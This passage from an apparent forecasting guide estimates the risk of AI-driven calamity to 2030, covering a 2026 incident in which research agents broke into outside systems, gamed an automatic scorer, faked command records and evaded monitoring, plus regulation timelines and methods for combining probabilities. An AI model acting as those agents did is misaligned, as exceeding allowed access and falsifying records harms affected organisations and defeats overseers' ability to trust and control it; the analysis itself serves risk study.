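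Experiments could replace some of these guesses. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to determine, among other things, whether an agent would have done something worse under different circumstances. Researchers could rerun the July agents on an isolated copy of the same systems, give them a chance to corrupt public files, and count how often they take it. OpenAI still has the model in restricted storage, so it could run this test.

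Precursors also provide a rough check on the forecast. Suppose ten incidents as serious as this one happen every year until the end of 2030. If each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a $10 billion calamity, the chance that at least one does is about 0.2%. If each has a 0.4% chance, the total is about 15%. The earlier estimate of 3% for loss of control corresponds to about 1 in 1,350 per incident, which is between those two rates. This calculation leaves out undetected incidents, and there may be many, since the Indian organisations never noticed the agents in their systems.

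### Two readings of the same incident

A likelihood ratio for the July incident has one part for the hazard (what the agents are able and inclined to do) and another for the response (how well people notice and stop them). It helps to keep them separate because the same incident can be bad news about one and good news about the other.

On the reassuring reading, the hazard came from unusual conditions that OpenAI had created. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents most involved also had far more time to reason than customers' agents get. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving its models the software and instructions that customers use cut their tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its previous level. Adrien Carreira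 of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). If strong models nearly always attack outside systems under such conditions, the incident was about as likely in a world that reaches 2031 safely as in one that doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The case for alarm begins with the agents' own reasoning, which shows that many recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, although at least one refused. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had become more common during training, because some of this behaviour had earned rewards. Other companies that train models in similar ways could get the same result. Impossible tasks are not rare, since a customer can accidentally set one by not giving an agent a password or file it needs. The 1% figure also comes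 from the company that sells the product.

The agents' attempts to cover their tracks are harder to interpret. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Greenblatt's (2026) summary describes the examples they saw as tests that were easy to notice, and says the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But people read the same transcripts, so the false records could have misled them too. Better fakes would also have been harder for the investigators to find.

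The evidence about the response is just as mixed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI failed to act on several signs. The worst failure was on 27 June, when the responders knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board but let the test continue. But Hugging Face, using its own AI, caught an attack by hundreds of agents within days. OpenAI announced its role one day after discovering it, stopped all use of the research model by 25 July and published a detailed account in August.

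The table shows how much reasonable people's forecasts could differ. It uses invented ratios and a forecaster who, on 1 July, gave a 2% chance to a $10 billion event started by agents against their operators' wishes.

| Reading | Hazard ratio | Response ratio | Product | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 1.5% |
| Mixed | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| Alarming | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.4% |

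The mixed reading fits the evidence best. Outsiders have confirmed the most worrying facts about the agents, while Hugging Face's quick detection and OpenAI's missed alerts roughly cancel out. The earlier estimate of 3% for this path already reflects the 2026 incidents, so applying these ratios to it would count those incidents twice.

The next incident will help us choose between the rows. If a developer stops its agents within hours of their first unauthorised step, the response ratio should fall. After everything OpenAI has published, no developer could claim to be surprised, so another delay of several weeks would be a worse sign than the first.

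### Two warning-shot questions

McCaslin and colleagues wrote their questions about deceptive and power-seeking AI in a project that ran from 2022 to 2023, well before any of these incidents, so a forecaster can test the July case against criteria that nobody adjusted to fit it. The deception question has a 2030 deadline and can resolve yes in three ways. The power-seeking question has a 2050 deadline and resolves yes if any behaviour on its list occurs.

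| Question | What it requires | Did the July incident meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, first route | An unintended action by a top developer's AI leads to an inquiry, which reports that the AI may have deceived its developers or deployers | Probably, if fooling the developer's automatic scorer counts |
| Deception, second route | The action causes at least $10,000 in damage, and a panel of experts concludes that the AI hid its plans from human observers or deceived them about its plans | Doubtful, because the investigators rarely found an intention to deceive people |
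| Deception, third route | A top developer publicly reports that its state-of-the-art AI behaved deceptively | Yes, since OpenAI's report describes "deception attempts" |
| Power-seeking | A developer tries to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $5 million, after it hacks, spreads itself or does something else on the list | Yes, if locking the model away counts as disabling it |

OpenAI has not published the research model's cost, but the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it almost certainly cost more than $5 million. Both questions therefore probably resolve yes, the second 24 years before its deadline.

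The short version of the deception question, which most readers see, mentions a costly incident, but the full criteria require one only for the second route. The third route is so loose that OpenAI arguably met it in 2024, when its safety document for o1 reported that a small share of the model's answers were deceptive. If so, the answer was already yes before July, and the break-in did not change it.

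The superforecasters had given the deception question a 32% chance and the power-seeking question a 38% chance. On average, they said that a yes would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 3.2 for deception and by 2.4 for power-seeking. The experts, who started from a much higher estimate of that risk, gave chances of 66% and 54% and multipliers of 1.1 and 1.4. Multiplying the superforecasters' two multipliers together to conclude that the risk is now 7.7 times as high would be wrong, because one incident answered both questions.

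Even a single multiplier may be too much. The deception question came from an interview with an expert who described an AI that does something bad or deceptive "at deployment", and a fault analysis that rules out a mistake. The July agents were in a test, and their target was a scoring program. Someone who had pictured a released product lying to its users has seen only part of what they were worried about, so a smaller revision is reasonable. But they should write down what was missing, because otherwise it is easy to dismiss each warning for not exactly matching what they feared.

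The previous section's list of indicators has similar entries on deception and on shutting down a power-seeking system. These entries should count only incidents after December 2026, and the deception entry would be more informative if it required an attempt to deceive people.

### Whether warning shots bring protection

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. A warning shot is an event that does limited harm but shows people a larger danger while they can still act. Some expect such events to make AI safer by forcing companies and governments to respond, while others expect a brief alarm and little change.

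McCaslin and colleagues' interviews contain both expectations. One interviewee imagined a major AI disaster that leads the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely. The resulting question is whether an international body with a budget of at least $20 million will oversee AI standards, with the United States and China as members and leaders who understand the extreme risks. It doesn't require a disaster first, so a yes would not show that a warning shot had prompted the coordination.

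Another interviewee imagined costly failures that nobody knows how to fix and few politicians care about. The question based on this is whether an AI event will cause at least 200 deaths or $2 billion in damage by 2040, followed by another such event at least two years later. The second event would be weak evidence that the response had failed, because it could easily happen even if governments had halved the chance of a repeat from 60% to 30%.

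After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants, and the regulator tightened operator training. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then changed the law so that it could approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency, and it used that power in the first weeks of Covid-19.

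An accident can still follow a near miss that engineers have noticed. After operators made a mistake at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, an engineer at the company that had built the reactor warned in early 1978 that operators elsewhere could do the same, but new instructions did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident there. At NASA, engineers found heat damage to the rubber seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before 1986. The shuttle came back safely each time, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and the *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

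These cases can't provide a success rate, because people remember ignored warnings that ended in disaster and usually forget those that led to a quiet repair. The cases do suggest that public harm provokes more action than a near miss that only insiders know about. OpenAI's conduct fits this pattern. After the internal signs in June and early July, it fixed particular weaknesses and resumed testing. After the public break-in, it shut down the model, delayed its most advanced training and began to rebuild its research security. But the later events were also much more serious, so publicity may not explain the difference.

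Whether a warning shot should lower a forecast depends on how much the response reduces the risk. If the incident shows that the risk is *k* times as high as the forecaster had thought, protective action has to remove a share of 1 − 1/*k* of that higher risk to return the forecast to where it was. That share is one third for the mixed reading's hazard ratio of 1.5 and two thirds for the alarming reading's ratio of 3.

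McCaslin and colleagues set a much lower bar in their question about an AI accident that kills more than a million people. They count the world's response as ineffective only if experts think it reduced the chance of a similar accident over the next three years by less than 10%. A 10% reduction would offset a *k* of just 1.11. A response could therefore pass their test and still leave a forecaster more worried than before the accident.

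One company's actions also address only part of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI accounts for a third of the danger from uncontrolled agents and that its new safeguards halve that share. The total danger then falls by a sixth, which is half the reduction the mixed reading requires. Other developers and governments would have to achieve the rest, and OpenAI expects models developed elsewhere, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

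## Forecasting what governments and companies will do

OpenAI's new safeguards address one company's share of the danger, so a forecast to 2030 also depends on what other companies and governments do. The forecasting method depends on the kind of event. When a law already sets a starting date, the forecaster begins with that date and allows for delay. For laws and treaties that don't exist yet, the forecaster takes a base rate from the record of similar ones. For company promises, the forecaster looks at whether companies have kept past promises when doing so was expensive.

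A group can follow the same procedure. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney held a workshop on whether the US government would lead a future project to build advanced AI. They gave the participants, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, data on comparable past innovations. Starting from the same data helps people see whether they disagree about history or about how far AI differs from it.

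### Dates already written into law

The EU's AI Act shows that legal deadlines can move by a year or more. Its duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to start.

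Some other dates have held.

| Rule | Original start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | On time |
| EU duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | On time |
| California's law on frontier models | January 2026 | On time |
| Colorado's AI Act | February 2026 | Delayed to June 2026, then replaced |
| EU powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | On time |
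| EU duties for high-risk uses | August 2026 | Delayed 16 months |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products | August 2027 | Delayed 12 months |
| EU ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | December 2026 | On time |

Five of the eight rules started on time, which gives the next one a 60% chance under Laplace's rule of succession. Which rules slipped is more useful than how many. All three rules for a small number of large model developers started on time, while all three that would have affected the many businesses using AI slipped. Colorado's rule never started in its original form. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department. EPIC, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version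 drops many safety and testing requirements.

New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large developers, and all three earlier rules for that group took effect on schedule, so Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance that this one will too. With less than a month to go, 95% is more reasonable. Audits in Illinois are due to begin in 2028, which leaves time for a lawsuit or a federal law to stop them, so a 70% chance that they begin on schedule seems fair.

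A reasonable forecast is a 65% chance that the EU's December 2027 date will hold. The three rules that slipped would suggest only 20%, but the two EU delays among them came from a single decision, and officials have since had more time to write the technical standards that companies need. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, about eight months before it took effect. If the Commission hasn't proposed another delay by April 2027, a new one would have to pass unusually fast, and the forecast should rise to about 90%.

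### Laws that do not exist yet

The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That is a base rate of about 12%, but the count mixes minor bills with major ones, and bills on frontier models attract stronger opposition. One such bill in Utah would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

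Some state will probably pass a new law, even though each bill is unlikely to pass. If ten states each considered a serious bill, and each bill independently had a 12% chance of passing, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one passed. The bills aren't independent, since a federal law or a court ruling could stop many at once.

A federal law is less likely. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. The November elections then gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial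 or major factor in their choice.

President Trump can still veto a bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and all the Democrats supported an override, it would also need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Majorities that large are possible on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But getting senators to agree on a detailed set of duties is harder than getting them to oppose a ban.

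The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, shows the difficulty. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the original version would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, now wants to allow stricter state laws and require audits of AI that helps build new AI. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

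For example, a forecaster might give a federal law on frontier models a 20% chance of passing before the next president takes office on 20 January 2029. If it hasn't passed by then, the chance of it passing by the end of 2030 might be 35%. The overall chance would then be 1 − 0.8 × 0.65 = 48%. But companies usually get a year or more to comply, so a law signed in 2030 would do little before the end of that year, and the 20% is more useful for forecasting harm by 2030.

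Limits on chip exports are more likely to become law because Congress may attach them to the defence bill, which it has passed every year since 1961. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House support adding them. A forecaster should therefore consider which bill a proposal is attached to as well as how popular it is.

The wording of a question about new laws also matters. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* requires a bill that explicitly mentions AI, creates binding requirements, and becomes law with the president's signature or over a veto. These criteria are clear, but a narrow law about AI-made images might satisfy them without affecting any path to a calamity.

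### Treaties and the US–China talks

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual example of a fast treaty. Governments began formal talks in December 1986 and signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989, 25 months after the talks began. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, in December 1953, and its statute took effect about 44 months later, in July 1957. An AI agreement begun in December 2026 would take effect in January 2029 at the Montreal Protocol's pace, or around August 2030 at the IAEA's.

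The comparison depends on the starting date. Scientists alarmed the public when they reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and the Montreal Protocol also took effect about 44 months later. Counting from the earlier warning or proposal, the ozone treaty took longer than the IAEA. Chemists had warned of the danger in 1974, more than 14 years before the treaty took effect, while the United States first proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, 11 years before the IAEA existed.

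Both cases are also successes, so they can't show how often negotiations fail. The American plan of 1946 failed, for instance, so it isn't counted in any average of how long treaties take.

The United States and China are still at an early stage of cooperating on AI. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, which use different names for the talks. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

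Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", but other accounts of the meeting don't confirm this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts say the new chip limits and an unfinished tariff deal will test the relationship. Until the text of an agreement appears, a forecaster should count the talks and the channel but not the guardrails.

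Governments can set up a channel quickly, but they can also easily ignore it. Washington and Moscow agreed on their nuclear hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel would be much better evidence of cooperation if one country used it to warn the other about an incident it had not already discovered.

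Binding limits would be far harder to agree on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Because the two governments don't trust each other, the proposal relies on verification. For such a system to be working by the end of 2030, negotiations would have to start soon and move about as fast as the historical successes. Neither government has said it wants such limits, so 5% is a generous estimate of the chance that this happens.

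### Will a government block a release?

The median LEAP expert gave a 25% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

If each date means the end of the year, these answers imply a chance of about 11% a year through 2028, 18% a year in 2029 and 2030, and 16% a year from 2031 to 2034. The experts thus expected pressure for a restriction to increase over the next few years and then level off. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that those who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new powers and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which suggested that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that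 governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

The US government's June order to Anthropic came two days after the survey closed, and it did not count because the models were already out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens. The order reportedly came after Amazon found a jailbreak that let Fable search for security flaws. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic built a system to detect and block such attempts.

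At the end of June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The restriction came before the public release, but it was formally a request, and the criterion required an order. Within three weeks of the survey, the government had therefore met each half of the criterion, but in different cases. Mantic displays a market question that also covers models already on sale, so an order like the one in June would count there.

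These two cases should raise the forecast, because they show that a US administration that dislikes regulation will still intervene when it sees a security threat. Older forecasts gave this possibility little weight. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023) showed a 1.9% chance that the United States would limit foreign access to some AI services before 2026. The order came in June 2026, five months after that deadline, so the forecast wasn't wrong, but anyone who had taken it to mean that such action was remote would have been surprised.

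There are also reasons to keep the increase small. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, and the administration may come to agree. Companies can also avoid a formal order by consulting the government early, as OpenAI did. A 35% chance by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2030 would reflect both the new evidence and these doubts.

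### Which promises companies keep

Companies are fairly good at publishing safety policies. At or after a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish one by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 (60%) that had done so by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The policies tend to leave room for judgment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that they have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

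Promises to stop are much less reliable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The Future of Life Institute urges the company to reverse changes in that version. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would let less careful developers catch up. That may be true, but it also means the old pledge would have failed exactly when the public needed it.

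Yet companies paused some work in 2026 without any law requiring it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and suspended riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another agent got past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

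OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later. If the newer model is safer, the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 worked as it should. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is, since OpenAI decided both when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to continue. There is reason for doubt, because the newer model was better able to evade monitoring in some tests.

These cases suggest that companies will pause for weeks after an embarrassing incident, but that a long pause by one company alone is unlikely. The chance that one of the three largest US developers voluntarily stops frontier training for six months before the end of 2030 seems to be about 10%. A six-week pause takes up only about 3% of the time to the deadline, so the delay itself reduces the risk very little, but the company may use those weeks to repair a fault that would otherwise have remained.

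The White House accord will be a new test. On 29 September, six companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new legal duties, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports, although its text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method.

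On 3 December the companies accepted some deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date.

All six companies, or the AI businesses they own, are among the 12 that published safety policies, so they will probably complete the paperwork. But the forecast probability that all six meet a deadline should be lower than the probability for any single company. If each has a 90% chance of hiring an auditor on time, independently of the others, the chance that all six do is 53%.

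### Adoption, enforcement and effect

A rule meant to prevent an AI calamity can fail to be adopted, to be enforced, or to make a calamity less likely. A signed accord or law shows only that the rule was adopted. Enforcement means that somebody checks whether companies comply and acts if they don't. Forecasters often treat adoption as if it had already made a calamity less likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law has a 50% chance of passing in time to cover the last two of the 4.1 years to the deadline. If it passes, there is a 60% chance that officials enforce it, and if they do, a 50% chance that it works. A law that works removes 30% of the risk while it is in force. The expected reduction over the whole period is

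0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × (2/4.1) = 2.2%

A law that could reduce the risk of a calamity by almost a third once it was working would lower an 8% chance only to about 7.8% in expectation. Passing it a year earlier would raise that expected benefit by half.

Several measures have reached different stages by December 2026.

| Measure | Adoption | Enforcement | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
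| US order on Fable 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic suspended access until the end of June | Anthropic improved its detection of jailbreaks |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | In force | Formal requests for information since August | None published |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No legal penalty; first deadline on 31 December | Too early |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | Depends on both governments using it | Too early |
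| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Not yet possible | Too early |

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could also withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

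Publicly visible enforcement has been milder so far. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The record of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms, suggests that fines will take years. The Commission has supervised platforms under that law since April 2023 and has made 20 preliminary findings of violations, but it has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The first fine came in December 2025, 32 months after supervision began. At that pace, the first fine for a developer of general-purpose AI would come around April 2029.

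Individual cases can be just as slow. The Commission opened proceedings against the shopping site Temu in October 2024 and reached preliminary findings on its checks for illegal products in November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products*). The Commission replies to critics that its decisions have to survive in court and that it aims to improve services, not to impose fines. It recently closed a case against Meta in return for promised changes. A low number of fines is therefore poor evidence that a law has no effect.

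To show that a rule had lowered the risk, investigators would need to measure something on the path to a calamity before and after the rule took effect, both at companies it covered and at similar companies it didn't. Suppose that outside testers plant sabotage attempts at several AI companies in 2027, and the median company takes ten days to notice. Illinois's audits then begin, and in 2029 the audited companies take two hours, while similar companies outside the law still take a week. This would be good evidence that the audits had helped. Without the unaudited group, better monitoring software could explain the whole improvement.

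Comparing places is harder, because companies often sell the same model everywhere. A safeguard that New York requires may also protect people in Texas, and the two states would then look alike even though the law had worked. Counts of reported incidents are also misleading, because a new reporting requirement will raise the number of reports even if incidents are falling.

The order on Fable 5 comes closest to having a visible effect. The government objected to a particular jailbreak, and Anthropic addressed it within weeks. But Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers no more help than other public models already did. If so, the repair made the model safer without making an attack much less likely. An independent test of what attackers could do with all available models, before and after the repair, would show whether Anthropic was right.

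### Regulation, restraint or better defences

Supporters of regulation argue that only law can bind the least careful developer. Anthropic has conceded part of this argument. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic's June essay says the world should have the option to slow frontier AI, but would have to coordinate the slowdown so that careless developers don't catch up. The industry replies that rules are slow and expensive. CCIA, a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single federal standard would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

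Voluntary restraint can work faster than regulation. A company can stop a training run the day it finds a problem, while a regulator may not learn of the problem for months. But the company can restart just as quickly, and its competitors gain on it while it waits.

Others put most of their hope in using AI for defence, for instance to find and repair software flaws before attackers use them. Anthropic has given Mythos to organisations for this purpose and in June extended access to about 150 more. Defence requires no agreement between rivals, and it also works against attackers who use open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) emphasises that no government can recall these models once people have downloaded them. Regulation can interfere with defence, as when the June order cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and all users of Fable. Defence protects much less against an AI company's own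 agents, and organisations that can't install repairs quickly will benefit least.

The most effective measure probably differs between the four paths. For cyberattacks, faster defence should help most by 2030, because open-weight models will weaken both company safeguards and release rules. For biological attacks, compulsory screening of DNA orders looks stronger, since it blocks a physical step whichever model the attacker uses. The heads of AI companies have themselves signed a letter calling for it. Loss of control begins inside the companies, so until audits are enforceable, most of the protection will come from the companies' own monitoring and pauses. For failures in hospitals, banks and power grids, the regulators who already inspect those organisations could require backup systems without a new AI law.

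A forecaster who relies on the Delphi study's mitigation figures should name the measures behind the reduction and check whether they can take effect before 2030.

### A calendar to 2030

The percentages are illustrative. They are chances that the event happens by the date given, and a forecaster can start scoring them within weeks.

| Date | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | All six signatories of the accord have hired an outside auditor | 50% |
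| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | 95% |
| 31 January 2027 | All six signatories have minimum internal standards in place | 60% |
| 1 February 2027 | The White House's Super Intelligence Force delivers its report | 60% |
| 2 December 2027 | EU duties for high-risk uses begin | 65% |
| End of 2028 | Audits in Illinois have begun | 70% |
| 2 August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk AI in products begin | 65% |
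| End of 2028 | The US, UK or EU has restricted the first release of an AI system | 35% |
| 20 January 2029 | A federal law on frontier models has passed | 20% |
| End of April 2029 | The EU has fined a developer of general-purpose AI | 50% |
| End of 2030 | The US, UK or EU has restricted the first release of an AI system | 60% |
| End of 2030 | A federal law on frontier models has passed | 48% |
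| End of 2030 | The US and China have verified limits on AI development in force | 5% |

The February 2027 date comes from Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), which reports that the force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities.

Many of these events are correlated. A serious incident in 2027 could lead to a blocked release, a federal law and closer talks with China within a year, while a period without one could pass with none of the three. Multiplying the percentages as though the events were independent would underestimate both the chance that all three happen and the chance that none do.

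Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less precise about timing. LEAP's 75% probability of a restricted release by 2034 suggests that by the mid-2030s governments will probably be deciding, at least occasionally, which models the public can use. Audits and incident reports could be routine by then in the United States and Europe, because several laws requiring them already exist. But legislators can weaken a law before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado.

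International inspection is harder to predict. If the first global AI safety summit, in November 2023, corresponds to the American proposal of 1946, then an AI agency created as slowly as the IAEA would open in late 2034. The IAEA did not begin comprehensive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the 1970s, more than a decade after it was founded. An AI agency may therefore exist by the mid-2030s and still lack the power to inspect data centres.

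## Combining the estimates and revising them

The forecaster now has one estimate from past harm, another from expert surveys and several for separate paths, and needs to combine them into a single number. This section uses LEAP's event as its example, which is an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 31 December 2030. The forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each path, adds the results across paths, pools the total with the other estimates and then revises the combined estimate as evidence arrives. Numbers without a named source are illustrative.

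### Multiplying the steps on a path

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
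| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

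The result is unstable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith used low and high values for the premises, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Critics call this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with the statistician Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 75%. The early forecast may have been reasonable, but a candidate who passes four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, which is hard to adjust for in advance.

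People also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so each extra stage tends to lower the product. If six stages each have a 90% chance, the product is 53%, but a cautious person who gives each of them 75% gets 18%. Some of the listed stages may also be unnecessary, because the event can happen in another way. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, recommends not using the method at all.

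That goes too far, because the multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and some events do need many things to happen. Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He accepts that catastrophes could happen without all his premises being true, and would add one or two percentage points for them.

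The cyberattack path in the worked example has five steps. Each row gives the chance that at least one attack passes the step by the end of 2030, if at least one has passed the steps above it.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Attackers use a capable model against a hospital, utility or payment system | 95% |
| They get into the network | 90% |
| They take over the accounts that control it | 80% |
| They go unnoticed for long enough | 40% |
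| The attack kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 25% |

The product is about 7%. Filling in the fourth row by picturing a typical hospital would repeat Silver's mistake, because a hospital that has already lost control of its accounts is probably worse defended than most. If the right figure is 60%, the path's total rises to 10%. The rows cover all attackers over four years, so the chances are much higher than they would be for a single attack.

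### Adding up the paths

A calamity can come from any path, so the forecaster needs the chance of at least one. For two events A and B, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give these limits:

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

The chance that at least one of A and B happens is at its lower limit if the less likely event happens only when the other does. It is at its upper limit if the two never happen together or, when P(A) + P(B) exceeds 1, if at least one always happens. If the events are independent, the chance is 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)), which lies between the limits.

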